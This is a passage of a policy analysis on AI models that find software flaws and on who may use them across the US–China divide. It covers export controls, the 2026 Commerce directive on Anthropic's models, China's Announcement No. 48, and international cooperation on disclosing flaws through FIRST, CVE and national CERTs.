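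Chinese labs may have stronger models than the ones they publish. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. Moonshot therefore probably has a version that is better at writing exploits than the public one, and the Chinese government could ask for it.

A Chinese camera maker probably has to wait about as long as the published estimates suggest. Those estimates are much less reliable for the Ministry of State Security, which may have models that no outsider has tested.

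### What Chinese defenders already have

Z.ai runs the closest Chinese counterpart to Glasswing. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Z.ai also offers free scans to open-source maintainers, as Anthropic does.

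Z.ai lists 2,436 flaws that its models found in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel, but this total doesn't measure how many have been fixed. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that some of the flaws were in Android, Windows and macOS, and that Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with two universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, and security companies such as Venustech and Qi An Xin.

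None of the named participants mainly makes routers or cameras. Qi An Xin owns Legendsec, which had agreed to supply flaws each year to CNNVD, the intelligence ministry's database. A Chinese model can therefore find flaws in American software, and Chinese intelligence can learn of them, without anyone in China using Mythos.

By April, the Chinese security company 360 said its AI had found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office, according to Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026). In June it unveiled Tulongfeng, the system it says found 3,432 flaws. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, estimated that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones. The Decoder reported that 360 tries to make up for this by combining AI agents with human expertise and automated tools.

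Universities are focusing more on training people. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a June alliance among Xidian University, other universities, and companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Qi An Xin. The alliance opened a test network for practicing attack and defense, and a Xidian team released an AI model for cryptography research. The article gives no figures for flaws found or fixed.

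### Reactions in China

In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Writing in the journal of China's internet regulator, he warned that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this seriously endangered China's critical infrastructure. He didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China. He also criticized "closed-source ecosystems" and described AI as an international public good.

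Chen's fears are almost the same as those American officials have about a Chinese Mythos. He didn't discuss China's own hacking, and his ministry runs CNNVD, so his statements are weak evidence about which country behaves better. His worry can still be sincere, since a minister responsible for Chinese networks would have reason to fear these models even if his own hackers used similar ones.

In a complaint translated by ChinaTalk, IDC analysts make a more specific argument about Glasswing. Mythos has found many serious flaws in open-source software used in China and elsewhere, and Glasswing's members can start fixing those flaws before Chinese vendors hear of them.

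Once a maintainer publishes a fix, anyone in China can install it, so the disadvantage lasts from the discovery until the fix, which can be a long time. In early November, Anthropic had yet to report almost 33,000 of its candidate flaws to any maintainer. Most were probably waiting for review, but a Chinese bank that may be running the affected software can't tell whether they are waiting or being deliberately withheld.

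Others in China see exclusion as a reason for self-reliance. Zhou said that a weapon this powerful "cannot be held only by others", according to Quartz (2026), and that China couldn't wait for its models to catch up before it began looking for flaws. He sells tools for finding them, so he benefits from the alarm. IDC's analysts are less confident, citing a shortage of specialists in AI security. Founder Park, the publication that satirized Glasswing, worried that Chinese labs would fall further behind once they could no longer study or distill the best American models.

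So far, events have supported Zhou more than Founder Park. But 360 was already building its system when Anthropic announced Glasswing, so these events don't show that the program caused the Chinese effort. Admitting a few Chinese vendors probably wouldn't have persuaded 360 to stop.

### What a few months are worth

In June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that progress in freely available models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos irrelevant. If Hikvision can run K3.1 Pro on its own source code, the Chinese state could learn nearly as much whether or not Hikvision has access to Mythos.

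There is good evidence that exclusion doesn't keep AI away from Chinese state-affiliated hackers, either. In *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026) cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, which saw these groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models to scout targets and develop malware. They might still gain from a better model, though.

A few months can be enough to repair the most important software. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox with Mythos Preview suggest that a similar team could fix a great deal in four and a half months. Hikvision, which needed about three months to patch its 2021 flaw, would have time for one or two rounds of updates. But even well-funded defenders haven't finished patching. In late October, more than six months after Glasswing began, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described defenders still rushing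 to patch during a wave of critical disclosures that people had started calling "Black October".

The head start can also end well before a Chinese model catches up. In October, Jaeho Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits from Firefox fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. A weaker model can use published fixes to exploit flaws that a stronger one found, so a lead in finding flaws mostly protects people whose devices update quickly.

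The same months would be valuable to a rival government. Suppose Hikvision had started supervised sessions with Mythos 5 in June instead of waiting for K3.1 Pro in October. At ten repairs a month, the rate in the earlier example, it could have fixed about 45 flaws in that time. Under China's reporting rule, the state would also have learned of those flaws months earlier. A shorter gap between access to the two models reduces both the benefit and the risk. If Chinese models trail by less at finding flaws than at exploiting them, the vendor should get findings and draft repairs from the session, but no exploits beyond those needed to confirm a flaw.

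Excluded vendors can still lag after a Chinese lab matches one American model. Anthropic includes "new models moving forward" in its verification program, and when K3.1 Pro came out in October, the program already offered Mythos 5.1, a newer version than the one K3.1 Pro matched. An excluded vendor may therefore stay several months behind approved competitors indefinitely and find each new set of flaws that much later.

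Exclusion also moves some of the work to places where American companies can't see it. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including two university students in Hunan, that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic could spot them because they were using Claude. If the students had run Moonshot's Kimi on their own computers, neither company would have had logs to check. A supervised session would have the same weakness, since a vendor could behave well there and use Kimi for anything it wanted to hide.

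### The vendors with the fewest alternatives

Tencent and Alibaba train their own models, so they lose the least from exclusion. A small router maker in Shenzhen can rent a Chinese model cheaply. AISI estimated that a long attack test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it matched. But the router maker still has to pay people to check the findings and write patches, and it may have only a few engineers.

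A vendor also has to decide who sees its source code. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of at least 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. A company that can't afford that much hardware must either use a smaller model or upload its code to someone else's machines.

Russian and Iranian vendors are in a worse position. No lab from either country appears among the leaders in these comparisons, and the partners that Z.ai has publicly named are Chinese. During the months when a new model is available only to approved defenders, these vendors may have no access to anything comparable. Afterward they can download the weights of a Chinese model if they have the hardware to run it, or rent a Chinese service and let a company under Chinese law see their private code and its flaws. A Russian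 maker of industrial equipment might reasonably refuse to expose its code this way.

Exclusion therefore lasts longest for vendors that fewer people outside their own countries depend on. Open-source code maintained in Russia is an important exception, but a developer in Germany can, for example, scan fast-glob with Mythos today and send the patch to its maintainer, Malinochkin.

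## What US and Chinese export controls and sanctions permit

An American developer who emails Malinochkin a patch has to check two sets of US rules, while a developer in Germany mainly has to consider German and EU law. The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technical information, and the Treasury restricts dealings with people and companies it has sanctioned. Neither department wrote its rules with AI that finds software flaws in mind, but in June 2026 Commerce extended its rules to cover Anthropic's newest models.

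### The rules an American company has to check

The US Commerce Department put Hikvision on the Entity List in 2019 because of the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The decision was unrelated to unpatched flaws. The listing restricts exports to the company, so Americans may still buy cameras from it.

Trade politics also affects which companies are on the list. In June 2026 the US put off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to it, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion center (2026). An early-access program that treated every unlisted company as safe would therefore rely partly on the state of trade negotiations.

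For most of the list's history, a company's subsidiaries escaped unless the list named them too. Commerce's affiliates rule, published on September 30, 2025, extended the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by 50 percent or more. Commerce suspended the rule that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the two countries. In December 2026, an American company can therefore still export to an unlisted Hikvision subsidiary in Europe on ordinary terms, as long as it has no reason to think the parent will end up with the goods. If Commerce lets the suspension lapse in January, the subsidiary will need a license as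 its parent does. (Anthropic's own ownership rule shuts it out either way.)

Treasury sanctions are stricter, because Americans generally can't provide any service to a sanctioned party. The Treasury adds sanctioned owners' stakes together when it applies its 50 percent ownership test, so the test covers a company owned 30 percent by one sanctioned party and 20 percent by another. The Treasury also checks whether the stake is at least half at each step in a chain of ownership. The test would therefore cover the German software firm in the earlier Luxembourg example if the Chinese company at the top were under sanctions.

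An extra restriction applies to Russia. In 2024 the Treasury barred Americans from providing anyone in the country with IT consulting and design services, or with cloud services for some business and engineering software. Nobody has said publicly whether an account with an AI model that reviews code counts as IT consulting.

The deemed-export rule applies inside the United States. If an engineer at an American company shows controlled technical information to a Chinese colleague in California, the Commerce Department treats the disclosure as an export to China. The rule covers technology and source code, but not running a finished program. It doesn't apply to permanent residents.

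### Using a model, reporting a flaw and publishing a patch

The US Commerce Department told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer use software remotely isn't an export of the software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By that reasoning, the Entity List would not stop Anthropic from giving Hikvision an account, but some of the model's answers could still contain technology that needs a license.

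A private flaw report is different because it sends technical information to the vendor. A report that tells Hikvision how an unpublished flaw works and how to repair it may well be an export that needs a license. Commerce's treatment of Huawei supports this reading. When Commerce tightened the restrictions on Huawei in 2020, it included an exemption for telling the company about security flaws in its equipment, as part of research needed to keep existing networks reliable. That exemption would be unnecessary if flaw reports never needed a license. Hikvision's entry on the list has no such exemption.

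Publishing a patch is the easiest of the three. Export rules generally don't cover software and information that anyone can obtain without restriction, so an American can post a Linux kernel patch even knowing that Hikvision will copy it. A firmware update that a company gives only to paying customers doesn't count as published.

The law therefore makes it easiest to tell Hikvision about a flaw after it becomes public, when criminals can also read about it. A notify-only program would run into this problem immediately, because its purpose is to warn the vendor first. The Commerce Department could solve it by extending Huawei's exemption to every listed vendor whose products people still use, without changing anyone's access to AI.

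### The 2021 controls on hacking tools

Another set of rules covers tools for breaking into computers. Commerce published the rules in October 2021 and revised them in May 2022, following an agreement by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. They cover software specially designed to generate, deliver or control what they call "intrusion software", and the technology for developing such intrusion software, but they don't restrict exploits as such.

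In 2015, security researchers objected to an earlier draft of the US rules because it could have required a license for ordinary flaw reports. In the final rules, the control on intrusion technology doesn't apply when someone shares the technology to report a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, to analyze the flaw with them, or to respond to an attack.

License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) allows many cybersecurity exports without an individual license. It doesn't cover Iran or North Korea, and it usually doesn't cover government users in China. Private Chinese companies can receive exports under it for a few purposes, including flaw disclosure. But exporters generally can't use license exceptions to supply companies on the Entity List, which includes Hikvision, so ACE wouldn't help an American firm report a flaw to Hikvision.

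Lawyers have read the rules as stricter than the exclusion suggests. In 2022, *US-China Tech*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, warned that an American company would need a license before sending any security alert to a Chinese business partner that the state partly owns or operates. Microsoft complained that the requirements were "so complex and burdensome" that they would discourage cooperation, because companies would have to check a recipient's government ties before warning it. BIS refused to remove or change the requirement, citing national security and foreign policy.

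Linklaters' reading seems too broad, because a plain description of a flaw contains no hacking tool and the exclusion covers much of the remaining detail. Still, a company's lawyers may well follow it out of caution. An engineer who has just found a serious flaw in a Chinese partner's product would then have to wait while someone traced the partner's shareholders.

It's also unclear whether the controls cover a model like Mythos. The model can write exploits, but Anthropic sells it as a general-purpose system, which is hard to describe as "specially designed" for intrusion. GPT-6 Cyber is more specialized, but a model for finding and repairing flaws still isn't obviously an intrusion tool. Commerce didn't cite these controls among its main grounds when it restricted Mythos in June. It may have doubted that they applied, or it may have wanted an order that ACE's exceptions couldn't weaken.

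### When the two countries' rules collide

Suppose an American firewall maker has engineers in Shanghai, and one of them finds a flaw in its product on a Monday. China's 48-hour rule requires the Chinese subsidiary to report the flaw to the industry ministry by Wednesday. If the report contains controlled American technology, sending it may require a US license, which usually takes weeks. The company could face civil or criminal penalties in the United States if it reports without the license, or a fine in China if it waits for one.

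A short description of the flaw may satisfy the ministry without breaking American law, since the ministry's form makes proof-of-concept code optional. But the ministry can ask for more, and the company then has to choose which government to obey. The exclusion for flaw disclosure may not help, because it covers reports to those responsible for repairing the flaw or coordinating the repair, and it is doubtful that a ministry that shares reports with an intelligence office qualifies.

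The company has more choice if its American staff find the flaw. Linklaters reads the Chinese regulations as covering subsidiaries in China but not companies registered abroad. Headquarters could therefore keep the details from its engineers in Shanghai until a patch is ready. This would probably be lawful in both countries, but those engineers may know the code best, and they could not help write the patch.

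For members of early-access programs, the problem grows with the number of findings. A company that finds two serious flaws a year can have a lawyer review each one, but if Mythos finds 200 in a month, the company needs a standing rule about which offices may see them. Anthropic could reasonably ask Apple, Microsoft and Cisco for such a rule before it asks anything about a camera maker in Hangzhou.

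### Eighteen days in June

The US Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in what exporters call an is-informed letter, that it needs a license for specified exports even if no published rule requires one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule.

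On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a notice signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any export of the Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including foreign Anthropic employees in the United States. The notice followed an American company's warning to senior officials about a Fable 5 jailbreak that Anthropic described as narrow.

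The letter went much further than the deemed-export rule because it didn't distinguish between foreign countries. Under that rule, an engineer's nationality matters only when the technology needs a license for that engineer's country, so a Canadian can see a lot of technology that a Chinese citizen can't. The government hasn't published the letter, and accounts differ on whether it referred to foreign "persons" or foreign "nationals". The wording matters to green card holders, who are foreign nationals but don't count as foreign persons under export rules.

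Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Checking who logged in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies had built the models into their own tools, so a foreign employee could reach Fable 5 through a sales platform without opening Claude.

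On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, which selected organizations could now use again. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained off for everyone. That makes some sense if officials cared more about who the users were than about the safeguards, but it fits poorly with a dispute that began over a safeguard in Fable 5.

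The second letter also removed the nationality test for people inside an approved organization. A Chinese engineer at an approved power company could use Mythos 5, but an American at an unapproved organization could not. This is closer to how Anthropic already vetted its partners.

On June 30, four days after the exemption took effect, Commerce withdrew the whole directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

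### Did Commerce have the authority?

The June 12 letter cited two legal grounds, and Mayer Brown finds problems with both.

One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging" technologies essential to national security. The section supports the government in one respect, because it mentions telling a single company that it needs a license as a way to impose such a control. But it applies to technology that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment, and the government hasn't pointed to such a process for Mythos. The act also defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't name that item. The AI Diffusion Rule had at least named one, model weights.

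The export regulations list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but Mayer Brown notes that this wording dates back to at least 1996, when the drafters can't have meant AI systems.

The letter also relied on a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when exports risk reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This ground fits the facts better, because a model that writes working exploits would interest those users. But the regulation covers only those countries, while the letter also applied to Canadians and Britons. It also covers only the intelligence arms of armed forces, and China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian agency.

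Both grounds depend on treating remote access as an export, which contradicts the three advisory opinions. Those opinions remained on the BIS website after the letter went out. An agency can change its position, but courts usually expect it to acknowledge and explain the change, especially when an industry has relied on the earlier view.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle the question. It would let Commerce extend existing export controls to foreign persons who use an American item remotely over a network. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill has not become law. In *H.R. 2683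 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it on June 25, the day before Lutnick's second letter.

The bill's Senate sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, say the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks the power it used in June. That inference is reasonable but not decisive. Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and a bill that has passed only one chamber is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant.

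Commerce's November 2026 rule on rented chips is more cautious, because it regulates hardware shipments and doesn't require Commerce to classify each customer's use as an export. Commerce can't easily copy that approach for Mythos, since Anthropic's models run largely on computers already in the United States.

A court could have decided the matter. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its litigation software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority under the 2018 act and the emergency-powers law that supports many sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction.

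Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, and the press has not reported a ruling. The government could argue that nothing is left for a court to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce might send the same letter again, and courts sometimes continue to hear a case for that reason.

| Legal question | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can Commerce restrict a model as an "emerging technology"? | No reported court ruling; Commerce withdrew the order |
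| Can it use the military-intelligence rule against all foreigners? | No reported court ruling; no precedent |
| Is remote access an export? | Three opinions say no; the June order assumed yes |
| Will Congress give Commerce clear power over remote access? | The House has passed a bill; the Senate has not |
| Will Legion's lawsuit decide any of this? | No reported ruling |

Commerce probably could have defended an order about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but would have struggled to defend one that covered every foreigner. The legal limit may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and didn't sue, and a company that needs Washington's cooperation on its next model has good reason not to sue. If an AI company wanted to admit a Chinese vendor, all its customers could lose access for 18 days even if it had a strong legal argument.

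The Remote Access Security Act, if passed, would make the law clearer and, for listed vendors, stricter. Hikvision's license requirement already covers everything subject to the export rules. If Commerce extended that requirement to remote access, and the results of a supervised session with Mythos counted as access to the model, the session could need a license even if Hikvision's engineers never typed a prompt.

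### China's Announcement No. 48

China has also begun to restrict AI exports. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The public had until November 15 to comment.

China's draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. It would restrict exports of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology, so exporters would need a license. The draft would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), an article by the business news outlet Caixin.

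In questions and answers carried by Xinhua (2026), the commerce ministry said that tools for generating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure and government systems, and would be dangerous in the hands of non-state groups. It also said the changes weren't aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the changes as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of technology it considers vital in its competition with Washington. Both accounts could be true, and both could also apply to the American order in June.

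The draft's controls apply when restricted technology leaves China. If a Chinese company installs a covered model on a customer's servers in Brazil, it needs a license. If the customer uses the same model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another), the model stays in China and the controls on large models don't apply. The US Commerce Department made much the same distinction in its old advisory opinions.

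This would make it easier for a Chinese company to sell scans for software flaws abroad than to sell the scanner itself. 360 could need a license to install its system at a Brazilian phone company, but probably not to let the phone company use it online. The ministry's explanation covers services based on restricted models but doesn't discuss services that use prohibited technology, so the operator of a website offering AI-written malware can't assume that the service qualifies.

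The draft treats open models more leniently. It does not cover technology that is already public, and it promises automatic licenses for future open-source releases almost as soon as a company files. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the threshold Caixin reported. Malinochkin could still download a successor to K3.1 Pro under these rules if Moonshot published one and the Chinese government kept licenses automatic. Prakash is right that nobody can switch off an open model whose weights India has already downloaded, but Beijing would have a legal way to hold back the next version.

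Since October 16, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement lasts until the revised catalog takes effect. It applies when a company sells ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It also covers deals that had begun but weren't finished. The company has to identify the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the deal's value.

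*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reports that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 to release models openly and license them abroad. It adds that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. Registration therefore didn't open a new market, but it gave the ministry a record of who was taking the technology and where.

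Chinese law as written would make reciprocity fairly simple. If a Chinese lab built the best model for finding flaws, it could offer Cisco an online account without an export license for the model. China's 2021 regulations would also let the lab tell Cisco about unpublished flaws in Cisco's own products. Beijing still might not allow this in practice, because a ministry can discourage an export without a written rule.

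### Four people who might want access

The table applies American law as it stood in early December 2026 to a vendor such as Hikvision, to a small Shenzhen router maker that isn't on any list, to a maintainer in Moscow, and to a foreign engineer at an American company in an early-access program. It leaves out the AI companies' own rules, which bar everyone in the first four rows whatever the law permits.

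| Who | Using the model remotely | Receiving a private flaw report | Using a published patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese vendor on the Entity List | Unclear: the old opinions say access isn't an export, but the June order treated it as one | License probably needed for unpublished technical details; Huawei has an exemption | Allowed |
| Chinese vendor not on the list | Probably allowed, unless it serves military intelligence | Generally allowed; hacking tools may need a license | Allowed |
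| Russian maintainer, employer not sanctioned | Unclear, because of the Treasury's limits on IT services | Generally allowed | Allowed |
| Russian maintainer working for a sanctioned company | Barred if the account serves the employer; otherwise unclear | Unclear; asking for a fix may count as a prohibited dealing | Allowed |
| Foreign employee of an American partner | Allowed since June 30, unless Commerce sends a new letter | Generally allowed; controlled technology may need a deemed-export license | Allowed |

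## Whether cross-border vulnerability cooperation still works

American law generally lets a researcher privately report a flaw to a Shenzhen router maker that isn't on a restricted-party list. The researcher still has to find someone there who will act on the report, and once the flaw is public, everyone needs a common name for it. A worldwide forum of response teams, the CVE numbering system and agreements between national CERTs have supported this work for decades. Sanctions and the war in Ukraine have hurt the forum and the agreements much more than the numbering system.

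### FIRST and the teams it suspended

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an American nonprofit founded in 1990. Its members include national CERTs, banks and the security teams of large manufacturers. They share contact details and technical signs of attacks, such as the addresses of servers that control a botnet, and meet at conferences. Existing members sponsor new ones. FIRST has no shared database of unpatched flaws. A member that finds a flaw normally tells only the teams that need to know, so membership doesn't let China's CNCERT read about Cisco's unpublished flaws.

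FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019, about four months after the United States put the company on the Entity List. According to TechNode (2019), the forum regretted being forced into the decision and promised to work with Huawei and the American authorities to resolve it. It also asked governments to let response teams cooperate even under sanctions, warning that otherwise "the stability and security of the internet can be placed at risk".

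Huawei probably hasn't returned to FIRST. Ransomware.live's *CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, an outside directory updated in March 2026, credits FIRST for the details of seven Chinese teams: CNCERT and those of Hikvision, Dahua, ZTE, Alibaba, Tencent Cloud and China Mobile. But it credits a European network for Huawei's. If the directory is right, FIRST treats similar companies differently, because the Commerce Department added Hikvision and Dahua to the Entity List only weeks after FIRST suspended Huawei. Huawei arguably has a better legal case for membership today than Hikvision, since the department has exempted some flaw reports to Huawei from the list's restrictions but none to Hikvision.

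In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) temporarily suspended the Russian company Kaspersky's response team for industrial systems (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2022). CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet hostile to American foreign policy, reports that FIRST suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in general, including the Russian central bank's. American trade law doesn't fully explain Kaspersky's suspension, because the company wasn't yet on the Entity List. Kaspersky saw the dispute as a matter of trust, and complained that FIRST had abandoned the principle of impartial cooperation between experts from different countries.

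Suspension from FIRST didn't stop Kaspersky from reporting flaws. Three years later, Kaspersky told Google about the Chrome zero-day, which required only a contact address at Google and a reason for Google to take the report seriously. FIRST matters more to a little-known team, or when a flaw affects 50 vendors and someone has to reach them all on the same day.

### Who may give a flaw its number

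A CVE number identifies a specific flaw, so that people and security tools can refer to it consistently. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the CVE program with money from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In the early years MITRE assigned almost every number itself and fell badly behind. The CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) explains how "numbering authorities", mainly vendors that number flaws in their own products, took over most of the work.

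An authority reserves a number for a flaw, which takes seconds, and publishes a record once the flaw is public. The record needs at least a description and a public reference. Supervisors called Roots recruit and train the authorities, and MITRE and CISA are at the top of the hierarchy. An authority of last resort assigns numbers for products that no other authority covers. The share of records published by the program's last-resort authorities fell from 100 percent in 2016 to 16 percent by September 2024.

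Joining the CVE Program is easy. Its newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026), reports that 517 organizations in 43 countries participate, and that they pay no fee and sign no contract. ByteDance and the television maker TCL joined in early 2026. The newsletter also lists CVE Numbering Authorities that add extra detail to their records, including Alibaba, Dahua, Huawei and the phone maker Vivo from China, and Kaspersky and Yandex from Russia. Hikvision became an authority in 2018, according to *New CNA* (Evans, 2018).

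In September 2021, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authorities* page listed 11 authorities in China, two in Russia and 101 in the United States. The Chinese total, which has probably grown since, doesn't include TP-Link Systems, which the program's *TP-Link Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2025) lists as the 241st American authority.

Being a CVE Numbering Authority gives a company less access to vulnerability information than the title suggests. Hikvision may number flaws in its own cameras and recorders, and an older CVE Program list limits Alibaba's authority to the projects on its GitHub page. Researchers who want a number for a Hikvision flaw have to tell Hikvision about it, but they would have to do that anyway to get the flaw fixed. Hikvision doesn't see what Cisco has reserved, and the public entry for a reserved number has no technical details.

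Kaspersky's role is somewhat broader. It joined as a researcher, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *MITRE Grants Kaspersky Lab CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Status* (2017), and its industrial team looks for flaws in other companies' software. But it can assign CVE numbers only to flaws it already knows about. The announcement came in September 2017, the same month that the Department of Homeland Security, which sponsors the CVE program, told civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's software. The two decisions are compatible because assigning a number to a flaw doesn't give a company access to anyone's computer.

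A vendor that becomes a CVE numbering authority gains some control over when its flaws are disclosed. The CVE Program lists this control among the benefits of joining, and a vendor could use it to delay an embarrassing record, though a researcher can challenge the vendor through the program's dispute process. If Washington removed Hikvision as an authority, others could still assign CVE numbers to its flaws, so the removal would do little for American security and might make Hikvision's records less accurate.

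### The 2025 funding scare

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract to run the CVE Program would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, but some organizations had already reserved extra CVE numbers in case the program stopped. The CVE Program attributes that spring's jump in reservations to fears of a shutdown.

The CVE program's finances are now steadier. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiration, and cites unnamed sources who said CVE had become a protected item in CISA's budget. Even members of the CVE board haven't seen the terms, according to a daily.dev summary of the article. Other countries therefore can't judge how easily a future administration could cut the funding.

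CISA calls itself a "neutral steward" of the CVE program, but DIVD, a Dutch group that reports software flaws, has moved to the supervision of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* says that disclosure is "way too important to rely on just one organisation in one country" and cites American budget cuts. ENISA became a Root, which supervises authorities that assign CVE numbers, in November 2025. By August 2026 it supervised 20 authorities, eight of which had moved from MITRE, according to ENISA. ENISA reported in May that more than 90 European authorities could make the same move. They would all keep using CVE numbers, so supervision would be shared more widely while the catalog stayed whole.

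Europe has also prepared for a longer breakdown. ENISA opened its own vulnerability database in 2025. GCVE (2026), a system based in Luxembourg, lets organizations issue identifiers without a central office. A draft GCVE process would also let outsiders propose corrections to existing CVE records.

Edwards found that China's two national databases mostly repeat CVE's records. Russia's is much thinner, and in 2018 Recorded Future estimated that it covered only about a tenth of known flaws. Neither country has built a real substitute for CVE, and both benefit from this American-funded catalog that anyone can read. If they stopped using it, a phone company in Brazil might miss a warning about its Chinese routers because its tools didn't recognize the warning's ID number.

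### What national CERTs tell each other

China says that CNCERT has incident-response arrangements with 31 countries. Cary and Del Rosso couldn't find a list of the partners or the agreements, and when they asked, CNCERT pointed them to its press releases. They also couldn't tell whether the agreements let CNCERT collect information about flaws. The arrangements could involve only a contact number and an annual meeting. They could also help China learn of flaws that no Chinese vendor reported, if a partner in Africa or Central Asia passes on what it finds in American equipment.

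APCERT, the regional group for Asia and the Pacific, has brought together China's CNCERT and teams from Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan, and holds a yearly exercise. Taiwan's participation alongside China suggests that technical groups can keep cooperating despite a serious political dispute. But the teams mostly practice responding to attacks, such as by shutting down a server that sends malware. Sharing an unpatched flaw is riskier because every team that receives it could exploit it.

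The United States has no publicly known arrangement with Russia or China for sharing information about unpatched flaws. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 that their computer emergency response teams would exchange technical information about threats, but that cooperation collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea the next year. The two governments resumed expert talks in 2021, but in April 2022 a Russian security official said that Washington had closed the channel. The United States and China promised in 2015 to answer each other's requests for help with malicious activity. In September they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which might carry urgent warnings about flaws, though neither government has said that it will.

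### Reports that crossed the divide

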